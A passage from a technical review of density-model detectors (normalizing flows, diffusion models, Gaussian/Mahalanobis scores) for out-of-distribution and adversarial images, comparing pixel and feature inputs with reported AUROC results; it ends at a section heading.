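One remedy is to average each channel over all positions, which leaves 512 numbers. This dilutes local changes, because a change at one of the 64 positions shifts the average by only a sixty-fourth of its size. The other, which *SAFe* uses, is to treat each position as a separate sample. This keeps local changes at full strength and works for images of any size, but the flow does not model how neighbouring positions relate.

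The next step is to normalise the features. Järve and colleagues rescale every feature to mean zero and variance one. Cook and colleagues divide each feature vector by its length, because the length mostly reflects the classifier's confidence. Without this division, a flow can assign a low density to a clear picture of a cat just because its feature vector is unusually long. Dividing by length raised the AUROC from 85.6% to 96.5% for SVHN against CIFAR-10, and from 57.7% to 85.9% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

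Those tests used natural OOD images, but the same step could hide some attacks. PGD can keep raising the loss by lengthening the feature vector in the direction of the wrong class. A flow that receives only the vector's direction cannot detect this increase in length.

### Exact zeros and directions that hardly vary

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces every negative activation with zero. Suppose a feature is exactly zero for 60% of clean images. A flow can place that 60% in an interval of width w, where the density is 0.6/w. At w = 0.001 the log-density is 6.4 nats, and at w = 0.000001 it is 13.3 nats. Since the likelihood has no upper limit, training increases it more by narrowing these spikes than by modelling how the features vary together. The score may then depend mainly on how many activations are zero.

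*Flow++* (2019) explains that adding uniform noise to the pixel values prevents the same collapse in image flows. The fixed spacing between pixel values determines the right amount of noise. Activations have no fixed spacing, so the designer has to choose the amount.

The density also becomes degenerate if the features hardly vary in some directions, even if no single feature is constant. *Denoising Deep Generative Models* (2022) illustrates this with data on a curve in a plane. A model can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by concentrating its density around the curve, even if it puts most of the probability on the wrong part. Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, add that a finite training set is a set of isolated points, so a flow that memorised it would also have unbounded likelihood.

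Galperin and Köthe address this by adding fresh Gaussian noise to the data at every training step, which limits how narrow the density can usefully become. For their image flows they chose a standard deviation of 0.05. Below 0.01, two out of three training runs diverged, and above 0.5 the noise began to hide important structure. However, in the experiments of *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022), adding Gaussian noise and then training as usual was not enough to avoid the problem.

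Training with noise also shrinks the drop in log-density that signals an attack. Suppose clean features vary with a standard deviation of 0.001 in some direction and an attack shifts them by 0.01. In a Gaussian model, this shift lowers the log-density by 0.01²/(2 × 0.001²) = 50 nats. If the designer trains the model with noise of standard deviation 0.05, the drop is only 0.02 nats.

The alternative is to project the features onto fewer directions. Removing only the directions with zero variance makes a Gaussian density well defined but leaves non-linear dependencies. It also discards some evidence, because an activation that is always zero on clean images but positive on a new one is a clear sign that something is wrong. The designer can check for such activations separately.

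Removing directions with small but non-zero variance is riskier. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) examined the 512 final features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* A simple classifier using only the nine directions with the most variance was 94.1% accurate, as good as one using all 512. A classifier using the other 503 was only 20.5% accurate, but a distance computed from those 503 was better at separating SVHN from CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 94.1% against 88.1% for the top nine. FGSM images also varied more than clean images along the low-variance directions. This supports the earlier argument that attacks disturb directions the class scores barely use, and a projection chosen to preserve accuracy would remove those directions.

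### The residual flow

The simplest density model for features is a Gaussian. Lee and colleagues built the Mahalanobis detector on it in 2018, for both OOD and adversarial images. They compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, and score an image by its distance to the nearest class:

M(h) = max_c −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where clean features vary little.

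Zisselman and Tamar (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, extend this detector by showing that a Gaussian is itself a flow. Consider a flow that can only multiply by a matrix and add a vector, h = Az + b. The values that maximise the likelihood are the mean of the data for b and any A with AAᵀ = Σ. No gradient descent is necessary, because A comes directly from the eigenvectors Q and eigenvalues D of the covariance matrix. In the opposite direction,

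z = D^(−1/2) Qᵀ (h − μ_c)

Whitening rotates the features onto their principal directions and divides each resulting coordinate by its standard deviation. The squared length of the whitened vector z equals the Mahalanobis distance. If some eigenvalues are zero, Zisselman and Tamar drop those directions, so z has fewer dimensions.

They then add ten coupling blocks after the linear step, with permutations in between. A coupling block with s = 0 and t = 0 leaves its input unchanged, so they initialise the last layer of each s and t network to zero. The whole model is therefore identical to the Gaussian before training. They freeze the linear step and train only the blocks, which learn how the true distribution differs from a Gaussian. Training stops when the likelihood of 10,000 held-out images no longer rises.

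This starting point makes training more reliable. One test used features from the first selected layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with small ImageNet pictures as the OOD data. The residual flow began at the Gaussian's AUROC of 97.0% and rose steadily to 98.4%. An ordinary non-linear flow started lower, improved erratically and reached only 97.0%.

The full detector covers several layers:

1. Take the output at the end of each main block of the classifier and average it over positions.
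2. For each layer, fit one linear step to all classes, then train a separate set of coupling blocks for each class. CIFAR-100 therefore needs 100 flows per layer.
3. For a new image, find the class with the highest density at each layer.
4. Move each pixel by a small ε in the direction that raises this density, x + ε·sign(∇ₓ log p(h)), and compute the features again. This is an FGSM step with the log-density in place of the loss. It tends to widen the difference between clean and OOD images.
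5. Take the highest class density at each layer as that layer's score Sₗ, and add the scores with weights αₗ.

The weights come from logistic regression on both normal and abnormal images, so this detector is not trained on clean data alone. For the abnormal images, Zisselman and Tamar tried both 1,000 images from the OOD dataset itself and FGSM images, which serve as a substitute when no OOD data is available.

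The residual flow's gain over the Mahalanobis detector depends on which images are used to tune the weights. One test used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with scene photographs from the LSUN collection as OOD data and thresholds that accept 95% of clean images. With weights tuned on FGSM images, the Mahalanobis detector rejected 38.4% of the scenes and the flow rejected 70.4%. With weights tuned on LSUN images, the figures were 90.9% and 96.2%. The flow did worse than the Mahalanobis detector on SVHN images when the weights were tuned on FGSM images and the pixel adjustment of step 4 was left out, rejecting 57.2% against 66.5%. With the adjustment, it rejected 74.1%.

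The residual flow can miss some adversarial images because it picks the most probable class separately at each layer and never compares the choices. If an attacked image of a cat still has normal cat features at an early layer but has normal bus features at the last one, it can score high at both. Scoring every layer under the classifier's predicted class would reveal the mismatch, but it could also raise more false alarms when the classifier mislabels an unaltered image.

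### A single flow on the last layer

Cook and colleagues use a simpler design that doesn't need labels, abnormal examples or a combination of layers. They take features from the penultimate layer of a trained classifier, divide each vector by its length, and train a ten-block Glow flow on the normalised vectors for one pass through the training set. The score is log p(h), the log-density that the flow assigns to a normalised vector h.

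With CIFAR-10 as the clean data, the flow detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 96.1%, against 88.6% for the best of three detectors based on the classifier's outputs. On CIFAR-100, whose pictures resemble CIFAR-10's, it reached 85.9%, against 88.4% for the best alternative. The contrast was greater with ResNet50 on ImageNet. The flow detected textures with an AUROC of 98.2%, 7.8 points above the best alternative, but reached only 81.8% on photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection, where the best alternative reached 96.4%. The flow works best when the abnormal images look very different from the clean ones, but most adversarial images look almost the same.

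Training for only one epoch was deliberate. In one run the AUROC for SVHN fell from 96.1% after the first epoch to 84.4% after a thousand. The likelihood of the SVHN features rose along with that of the clean features, and the AUROC started to fall long before the flow showed ordinary overfitting. Part of the cause may be that vectors of length one all lie on a sphere, which has no volume, so the likelihood can again grow without limit. The best stopping point varied with the OOD dataset, so it cannot be found from clean data alone.

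Better density models were not reliably better detectors either. RealNVP, the weakest of three architectures as a density model, had the lowest AUROC on SVHN (92.1%, against 97.0% for Glow) but the highest on CIFAR-100 (86.3%). Ding and colleagues, who fitted diffusion models to features from another encoder, found that detection improved as the fit improved. The finding about early stopping therefore comes from one kind of flow on one kind of feature, and it might not carry over to other designs or to attacks.

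### Class-conditional flows at every position

*SAFe* applies flows to three feature maps, one from a vision transformer and two from a convolutional network. It trains the flows on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 labelled classes such as road, car and sky, and keeps only positions where a single label covers more than 90% of the patch.

Each flow receives the class as an extra input in its coupling layers. It maps each class to its own Gaussian, with a learned mean and spread, so it does not have to merge 19 clusters into one standard Gaussian. The class-conditional flow reached 68.7% average precision on a single map, compared with 58.0% for a flow with no class input.

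The class of a new patch is unknown, so *SAFe* adds up the densities under all classes, weighted by how common each class is in the training data:

p(h) = Σ_y p(h | y)·P(y)

The three flows produce likelihood maps on different scales. *SAFe* rescales each map by its median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect, and adds the results. The combined map reached an average precision of 82.5%, compared with 77.5% for the best single map. Unlike the logistic regression in the residual flow, this method does not fit its weights to abnormal examples.

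Because the sum covers all 19 classes, features that an attack has moved from "road" to a typical "car" would still pass.

The three flows have 258 million trainable parameters. Processing a 1024×2048-pixel image takes 7.7 seconds. The encoders and flows take about two seconds of that, and a separate segmentation model, which groups the scores into objects, takes the rest. The residual flow adds much less time. In Zisselman and Tamar's experiments, running the classifier took longer than running the flows.

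### Continuous flows and the likelihood integral

Coupling layers have a restricted form so that their determinants are easy to compute. A continuous flow avoids this restriction by replacing the stack of layers with a differential equation. The feature vector starts at h when t = 0 and moves with a velocity computed by a neural network v:

dh/dt = v(h, t)

The feature vector h reaches the flow output z at t = 1. Solving the differential equation backwards from z recovers h, so the map is invertible for any smooth network v.

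The density follows from the change-of-variables formula. In a short time dt, the vector moves to h + v·dt, and the Jacobian of that step is the identity matrix plus (∂v/∂h)·dt. For a very small dt, the log-determinant equals the trace of ∂v/∂h, the sum of its diagonal entries, times dt. Adding up all the steps gives

log p(h) = log p(z) + ∫₀¹ tr(∂v/∂h) dt

If a single feature has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the velocity v = −0.693·h halves every value as t goes from 0 to 1, which turns the distribution into a standard Gaussian. The trace of the velocity's Jacobian is −0.693 throughout. A feature of 3 moves to z = 1.5, where log p(z) = −2.044, so log p(h) = −2.044 − 0.693 = −2.737 nats. The usual formula for a Gaussian with standard deviation 2 gives the same value.

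With 512 features, computing the trace exactly takes 512 backward passes through the network at every time step. Hutchinson's estimator replaces them with one. It draws a vector e with random entries of +1 or −1 and computes eᵀ(∂v/∂h)e, which equals the trace on average. For a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 3), the vector (1, 1) gives 6 and (1, −1) gives 2, which average to the true trace, 4. The estimate from a single draw can be far from the true trace, so an image near the threshold might pass on one run and fail on the next. Averaging several draws reduces this error but takes longer.

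Flow matching trains v without computing the trace. The designer draws a clean vector and a random Gaussian vector, picks a random point on the straight line between them, and trains v to predict the direction of that line. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses such a flow to detect attempts to copy a model by querying it, and computes the likelihood integral only at run time.

A diffusion model also defines a continuous flow. Its designer adds noise to the features step by step until only Gaussian noise remains, and trains a network to estimate ∇ log p_t(h), the gradient of the log-density at noise level t. The noising process is random, but a deterministic equation, called the probability-flow equation, produces the same distribution at every t:

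dh/dt = a(h, t) − ½·b(t)²·∇ log p_t(h)

Here a is the systematic part of the noising process and b is the strength of the noise. The right-hand side replaces v in the likelihood integral. The resulting likelihood contains errors from the estimated gradient, the equation solver and the trace estimate, but papers call it exact because diffusion models otherwise provide only a lower bound.

Ding and colleagues trained such a model on ImageNet features in about 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and it scored 1,500 feature vectors per second. Järve and colleagues trained theirs for ten times as many epochs on an older card. This took about 200 minutes for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and 1,130 minutes for a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Fitting a Gaussian to the same features took less than a minute on a laptop processor.

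### Which number to use as the score

The fitted flow gives at least three scores: the log-likelihood log p(h), the log-likelihood given a class, and the distance of z from the origin. Since log p(z) equals a constant minus half the squared distance, using the distance alone drops the volume term from log p(h). The distance and the log-likelihood can therefore rank images differently in a non-linear flow, but they rank them identically in a linear flow, where the volume term is the same for every input.

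Järve and colleagues compared these scores on the 512 features of a ResNet-18. The table gives AUROCs in per cent. "Near" OOD images resemble the clean ones, and "far" ones include digits and textures.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p(h) | 87.29 | 91.74 | 76.23 | 79.38 | 52.24 | 63.83 |
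| log p(h) given the class | 87.22 | 91.70 | 76.25 | 79.27 | 50.02 | 60.72 |
| log p(z) | 89.36 | 92.54 | 75.87 | 78.05 | 59.09 | 71.05 |
| log-density of a simple Gaussian | 69.24 | 75.40 | 70.48 | 67.21 | 70.89 | 77.19 |

Dropping the volume term improved results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 but slightly hurt them on CIFAR-100. It also made the score useful earlier in training. After 59 epochs, log p(z) had begun to separate clean from OOD features, while log p(h), which includes the term, had not. On ImageNet-200, a Gaussian that ignores all correlations between features beat every likelihood from the diffusion model. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes. A residual flow is partly protected against this kind of failure because it starts from a Gaussian fit.

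Knowing the class made almost no difference on the CIFAR datasets. Kamoi and Kobayashi found the same for the Mahalanobis detector, where a single Gaussian for all classes scored 93.9% for SVHN against CIFAR-10, the same as the class-conditional version. *SAFe* gained much more from class information, but it uses the classes to fit a better density and then sums over them. All these comparisons use natural OOD images, which belong to none of the known classes, so class information could matter more for adversarial images.

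In high dimensions, almost all draws from a standard Gaussian lie at a distance close to √d from the origin. For d = 512, √d is 22.6, and about 95% of draws fall between 21.2 and 24.0. A feature vector that the flow maps to the origin has the highest possible log p(z), but the features of clean images practically never map there. A two-sided test on the distance of z from the origin can catch such a vector, because it flags distances that are too small as well as too large.

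In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) go further and test whether the entries of z look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. On a pixel flow trained on CIFAR-10, their test raised the AUROC for SVHN from 10.5% to 94.6%. Half of the test checks for regular patterns across the entries of z. This suits pixels, which have a spatial order, but the order of features in a pooled vector is arbitrary. A vector of 512 features also gives the test fewer entries than an image of 3,072 values.

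Le Lan and Dinh's objection also applies to the distance from the origin, since two flows that fit the data equally well can place the same image at different distances.

### Setting the threshold

Clean data is enough to set the false-alarm rate, whichever score the designer picks. Bomatter and colleagues point out that a poorly fitted flow misses more abnormal inputs but does not raise more false alarms, because the calibration data passes through the same flow. This holds only if clean images at run time come from the same source as the calibration images.

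When a flow models features, the images used to set the detection threshold must be new to both the classifier and the flow. A classifier's features tend to cluster more tightly for images it was trained on, so a threshold based on those images' scores would be too strict and would reject too many new clean images.

A detector that scores every position needs a threshold for rejecting the whole image. On a 1024×2048 picture, *SAFe* computes scores on a grid of 64 × 128 = 8,192 positions. If each position had a false-alarm rate of 5%, a typical clean image would contain about 410 flagged positions. The designer should therefore reduce these scores to one number, such as the lowest density or the share of positions below some value, and use clean images to calibrate the threshold for that number.

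## Natural shifts: the same kind of density model on pixels and on features

The evidence for preferring features comes mostly from experiments that fit the same kind of density model to pixels and to features. The abnormal images in these experiments come from other datasets or are clean images with ordinary damage such as blur, so the results show how well each design detects natural shifts, not adversarial attacks.

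### Higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a small Glow on CIFAR-10 and scored new images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the SVHN images 2.389. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the SVHN images had log-likelihoods about 2,290 nats higher on average, even though the model had never seen SVHN. A Glow trained on SVHN reached 2.057 on that dataset. Similarly, a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST averaged 1.833 bits per dimension on MNIST digits and 2.958 on new pictures of clothing.

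The inversion occurs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods than SVHN images. RealNVP, variational autoencoders and PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time, showed the same inversion. It appeared throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models did not remove it. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and Svendsen, 2026) reports the same problem in continuous flows for speech synthesis, so the problem does not require images or coupling layers.

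Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and SVHN images still had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. A detector that uses log p(z) alone can therefore fail in the same way. The volume term had at first seemed to be the cause because, when it could vary between images, it was clearly higher for SVHN, while log p(z) was slightly lower for SVHN, as a detector needs.

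For this constant-volume flow, they approximated the gap in average log-likelihood by expanding the log-density to second order around the mean image, which is similar for the two datasets. The gap is then a weighted sum of the differences between the datasets' pixel variances in the three colour channels. SVHN has the smaller variance in every channel and the weights cannot be negative, so the approximation predicts higher likelihoods for SVHN whatever the flow has learned. Consistent with this, moving all pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihoods of both datasets, and images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

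### How coupling layers come to fit almost any picture

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the coupling layers. Their layers shift before they scale, so x₂ becomes (x₂ + t) ⊙ exp(s), and the volume term is the sum of the entries of s. Training favours large values of s because they raise the volume term, but they also push the output away from the centre of the Gaussian unless x₂ + t is close to zero. So the likelihood is highest when −t is an accurate prediction of x₂ from x₁.

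If the prediction of one pixel value is off by e, the layer contributes s − e²·exp(2s)/2 to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. This contribution is largest when s = −log|e|, where it equals −log|e| − ½. Halving the error therefore adds log 2 = 0.69 nats, or one bit, for each pixel value. By this rough measure, the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between CIFAR-10 and SVHN means that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 predicts SVHN pixels with about half the error it makes on CIFAR-10 pixels.

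These predictions don't require any knowledge of objects. RealNVP's checkerboard split gives every predicted pixel visible neighbours, usually of a similar colour. The scales s were largest in plain backgrounds and large patches of one colour. A flow trained on clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits just as easily.

Kirichenko and colleagues then split the image into a top half and a bottom half, so that the layers could no longer rely on neighbouring pixels. The first layer predicted the bottom half from the top half poorly, but the second and third layers reproduced the missing half almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained on clothing cannot work out the top of a digit from its bottom alone. The first layer had encoded the top half in its changes to the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

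They tried two ways of blocking these shortcuts:

- A different split divides the image into quadrants, so that information about one quadrant has to pass through several layers before it can help predict that quadrant. Clothing then had higher likelihoods than digits on average. For a flow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the portraits and the SVHN images had similar likelihoods.
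- A bottleneck forces the networks that compute s and t to pass everything through a few numbers. With 10 or 50 numbers, a flow trained on clothing gave clothing much higher likelihoods than digits. With 100, the two overlapped more. On CelebA the bottleneck narrowed the gap, but SVHN images still had slightly higher likelihoods than the portraits.

Pixel flows can separate such datasets if trained to do so. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, and it separated the two cleanly. But the same flow still gave CelebA images likelihoods similar to those of CIFAR-10. Training against one kind of abnormal image did not carry over to another, so a pixel flow trained against one known attack may also miss others.

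### The same flow on an encoder's features

To compare features with pixels, Kirichenko and colleagues ran each image through EfficientNet, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted a RealNVP to the resulting 1,792 features. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for RealNVP on pixels and on features.

| Clean data | OOD data | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 99.99 |
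| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0 | 73.31 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 99.98 |

The flows trained on SVHN already worked on pixels, so features had little to improve there. Features helped more on the two dataset pairs with an inversion. For CelebA against SVHN, detection went from an almost complete failure to almost perfect. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, features removed the inversion, but an AUROC of 73% still means that if we take one image from each dataset, the two are ranked in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

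The comparison also changes more than the flow's input. EfficientNet had learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs and the pixel flow had not, so part of the gain may come from this outside data. The networks inside the flow also differed, changing from convolutional on pixels to fully connected on features. That change alone greatly improved Schirrmeister and colleagues' pixel flow.

Ding and colleagues used no training images from outside CIFAR-10. They trained one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels and another on the features of a ResNet18 trained only on CIFAR-10. The pixel model gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, while the feature model gave them lower ones. They show this in histograms and report no AUROC, but Järve and colleagues reached an AUROC of 93.9% on the same two datasets with a diffusion model on ResNet-18 features, using log p(z) as the score. Outside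 images are therefore unnecessary for separating these two datasets, although the encoder still had class labels that the pixel model lacked.

### The encoder matters more than the density model

Using features does not automatically remove the inversion. Ding and colleagues compared three vision transformer encoders, each trained without labels and producing 768 features. The clean data came from ImageNet and the OOD images from four other collections. The average AUROC was 93.2% with DINOv2, 87.2% with its predecessor DINO and 63.8% with MAE.

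DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, so its lead over the others could come from its data. But DINO and MAE share the same architecture and training images, and differ mainly in their training task. DINO learns to give different crops of a picture similar features, whereas MAE learns to fill in hidden patches by predicting pixels from their surroundings. Coupling layers also learn to predict pixels from their surroundings when trained on raw images. On photographs from iNaturalist, the likelihoods of MAE features had an AUROC of only 41.4%, so the inversion seen on pixels also occurred in feature space. Two detectors that use distances instead of likelihoods also fell below 50% on these photographs, which suggests that the features caused the problem, not the density model.

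For each of the three encoders, the average AUROCs of the likelihood and the two distances were within three percentage points of one another, but the best and worst encoders differed by almost 30 points. Results on medical images also depended on the encoder. With healthy tissue as clean data and tumours as abnormal data, likelihoods reached 89.4% on features from an encoder trained on tissue images, but only 61.3% on features from DINO.

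The density model worked less well on features from convolutional encoders. It averaged 95.2% on the ImageNet tests with a vision transformer trained with labels, but only 81.7% to 83.2% with three convolutional networks. On those three, a simple distance to the nearest clean features did better, at 85.2% to 89.7%. Ding and colleagues suggest that these networks' longer feature vectors need a larger density model, and note that ReLU skews the features' distribution. Monitoring an existing convolutional classifier with a likelihood over its own features may therefore work less well than the best published results suggest.

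With a strong enough encoder, the density model can be very simple. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, fitted a single Gaussian, without class labels, to features from DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2. They first reduced all images to 32×32 pixels so that differences in resolution could not reveal which images were OOD. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, the Gaussian reached an AUROC of at least 98.3% with each of three encoder sizes, whereas the AUROC for a diffusion model's likelihood on pixels is 9.1%.

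Larger encoders helped most with similar-looking images. From the smallest DINOv3 to the largest, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 rose from 86.4% to 97.0%, although for SVHN it fell from 99.7% to 98.3%. Barkley and colleagues also tested a more elaborate detector, which trains a diffusion model on the features and measures the slope and curvature of the log-density around each input. On two difficult collections, with a 200-class subset of ImageNet as clean data, the Gaussian averaged 70.7% with the smallest encoder and the diffusion detector averaged 61.4%. With the largest encoder, the averages were 88.7% and 88.2%. Since a Gaussian is a flow with only a linear step, these results suggest that the non-linear layers of a feature flow would add little, at least on natural shifts.

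### Corrupted images and the choice between encoders

Corruption is the natural shift closest to an attack, because it changes the pixels and leaves the object in place. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) tested corruption and unfamiliar objects, using diffusion models on the features of three encoders: DINOv2, a ResNet-50 and CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. The clean images came from CIFAR-10, and the corrupted images were CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of damage.

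The table gives AUROCs in per cent. For each encoder, Bhuyan trained one model on raw features and one on rescaled features, and the likelihood rows use the better of the two. The nearest-neighbour rows use the distance to the 50th nearest clean image in the same encoder's feature space.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, CLIP | 97.7 | 84.1 | 90.7 |
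| Likelihood, DINOv2 | 86.8 | 96.4 | 56.9 |
| Likelihood, ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 98.1 |
| Nearest neighbours, CLIP | 93.0 | 91.1 | 92.1 |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 86.7 |
| Nearest neighbours, ResNet-50 | 97.0 | 77.5 | 93.6 |
| All three likelihoods combined | 95.1 | 94.2 | 96.3 |

Likelihoods on DINOv2 features were excellent at detecting unfamiliar objects and close to guessing on corrupted images, while ResNet-50 features had the opposite strengths. Bhuyan attributes this to DINOv2's training, which makes its features resistant to corruption. When he blurred clean images and added noise, the average log-likelihood fell by 4,171 nats on rescaled ResNet-50 features but by only 81 on DINOv2 features. The size of this fall ranked the six models in the same order as their AUROC on corrupted images, though six models from three encoders are a small sample. A designer can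 measure this fall without any abnormal data.

The nearest-neighbour rows complicate the explanation, because distance to clean images detected corruption with an AUROC of 86.7% on the same DINOv2 features. The features had therefore kept much of the evidence, but the likelihood did not reflect it. The gap is similar for ResNet-50 features on SVHN, where distance reached 97.0% and likelihood 76.2%. These results go against the finding that the choice of detector hardly matters once the encoder is good. They also mean that a weak result from a feature flow does not prove that the features lack the signal.

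Since no single encoder handled every shift, Bhuyan combined them with Tippett's test, a classical rule that acts on the smallest of several p-values:

1. For each density model, replace an image's log-likelihood by the share of held-out clean images that score lower. This share is the p-value. For clean images it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a small value marks an unusual image.
2. For each encoder, take the smaller p-value of its two models. The smaller of two independent values averages 1/3 instead of 1/2, so compare the result with clean images again to restore an even spread.
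3. Take the smallest value across the three encoders, and flag the image if it lies below a threshold that 5% of clean images fail.

The rule can be used without abnormal data or a guess about which encoder will be useful, but it makes some abnormal images harder to detect. If the three encoders were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, the combination would flag 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of clean images. To bring that back to 5%, each encoder may flag only its lowest-scoring 1.7% of clean images. An abnormal image that only one encoder can detect therefore has to stand out more than it would with that encoder alone. In the table, the combination scores a little below the best single likelihood in every column, but it does not score badly in any of them.

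The combination worked less well with CIFAR-100 as the clean data. It detected SVHN with an AUROC of 80.6%, below CLIP alone at 90.3%, because the other two encoders added little except false alarms. A pixel method reached 98.5% on this pair by hiding parts of an image, filling them in with a diffusion model and measuring how different the result looks. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it fell to 56.8%, compared with 89.2% for the combined features. Pixels can therefore still be the better choice when the abnormality is in the general look of an image.

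### Flows on tabular data and repaired pixel flows

If pixels are the problem, likelihood should work on data that never consisted of pixels. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) tested this on 47 datasets of ordinary tables, such as measurements and records. A simple coupling flow had the highest average AUROC of 14 detectors, at 85.8%, and the next best had 83.6%. Its AUROC fell below 50% on only one dataset, where more than half of the other detectors also did worse than guessing.

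Kim and colleagues point to the smaller number of dimensions and the weaker correlations between columns. Their argument about dimension extends the entropy formula for the gap in average log-likelihood. If normal data is more spread out than abnormal data in every dimension, each dimension can slightly lower the average log-likelihood of normal data relative to that of abnormal data. Suppose each dimension lowers it by 0.03 nats, and log-likelihoods follow bell curves with the standard deviation √(d/2) derived earlier for a Gaussian. The AUROC is then 43% in 30 dimensions and 5% in 3,072.

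To test the effect of dimension, they compressed images into fewer, roughly independent components before fitting a RealNVP. With CIFAR-100 as clean data and SVHN as OOD data, reducing 1,024 components to 30 raised the AUROC from 8.4% to 34.9%. With the datasets swapped, the same reduction lowered it from 99.3% to 86.2%. Using fewer dimensions weakened the inversion but did not remove it, consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' view that high dimension alone cannot explain the failure.

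Correlation between values may explain part of the rest. Kim and colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10 images vary in 11 dimensions out of 3,072, while 512 features of CIFAR-10 images vary in 23. The features vary in more directions relative to their length, so a flow can't predict one value from another as easily. Flows on features also beat six other deep detectors on nine of ten image and text datasets. Their AUROC varied widely, from 95.3% on CIFAR-10 features to 58.4% on SVHN features, where none of the other six exceeded 57.7%.

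Kim and Yoon instead tried to correct the likelihoods that pixel flows assign. They use a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet to extract features, then compute the cosine similarity λ between a new image's features and those of the most similar training image. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4·(1 − λ) to the new image's pixels and score the noisy image with the flow. Images less similar to the training images get more noise, which lowers their likelihood. The AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 rose from 2.6% to 99.2%.

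The features account for nearly all of this repair's performance. The similarity λ alone, with no flow, reached an AUROC of 99.5%. Another variant, in which the flow received only noise of the chosen strength and no image, reached 99.4%. Kim and Yoon do not claim that their method beats λ, and they read the result as evidence that the flow's likelihood mostly tracks entropy.

To show that the flow can improve detection, they replaced λ with random values that only weakly separated clean from OOD images. With SVHN as clean data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the AUROC rose from 75.9% for these values alone to 81.6% with the flow. But the flow's unmodified likelihood reaches 99.7% on that pair, so the added noise removed most of the flow's ability to separate the two datasets.

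Fixes that don't use an encoder were less consistent. The two-sided test on the distance of z from the origin scored 93.4% for SVHN against CIFAR-10, but only 37.8% for CelebA against CIFAR-10 and 20.7% for MNIST against Fashion-MNIST. On that last pair, the plain likelihood of the same flow scored 88.0%.

### From natural shifts to attacks

Nalisnick and colleagues studied ordinary datasets rather than adversarial inputs. The difference matters for pixel flows, which give SVHN's house-number images high likelihoods because the images are smooth and their pixels are easy to predict. An attacker who adds dense noise to a photograph makes its pixels harder to predict. Kirichenko and colleagues sketch, but do not measure, a high-density region that includes smooth pictures of every kind and excludes noisy copies of the training images. If the sketch is right, a flow with an AUROC of 6% on SVHN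 could still have a high AUROC on some attacks.

Corrupted images are more similar to attacked ones, but their noise is not aimed at any network. If each of a unit's n inputs changes by ε and its weights have average magnitude m, an attacker can shift the unit's weighted sum by εmn. Random changes mostly cancel and shift it by about εm√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker's shift is √3,072, or about 55, times as large. An encoder whose features barely respond to blur and noise can therefore still respond strongly to an attack that uses its gradients. If the attack targets a different network, the encoder's features may hardly change, and a density model of those features would detect little.

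Detection depends as much on where the features end up as on how far they move. Nothing pushes the features of a house number towards the region where clean CIFAR-10 features are common, so a good encoder can leave them outside it. But an attack on the classifier has to move the features into the region of a wrong class. If the flow models those features, the attack directly changes the detector's input, even when the attacker doesn't know the detector exists.

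## Adversarial images scored by density models of pixels

Pixel density models can detect some adversarial images, even though they fail on images of house numbers. In tests, they detected attacks that shift every pixel by several brightness steps. For smaller changes, detection ranged from complete to almost none, depending on how the attacker searched for the adversarial image.

### Dense noise lowers the likelihood

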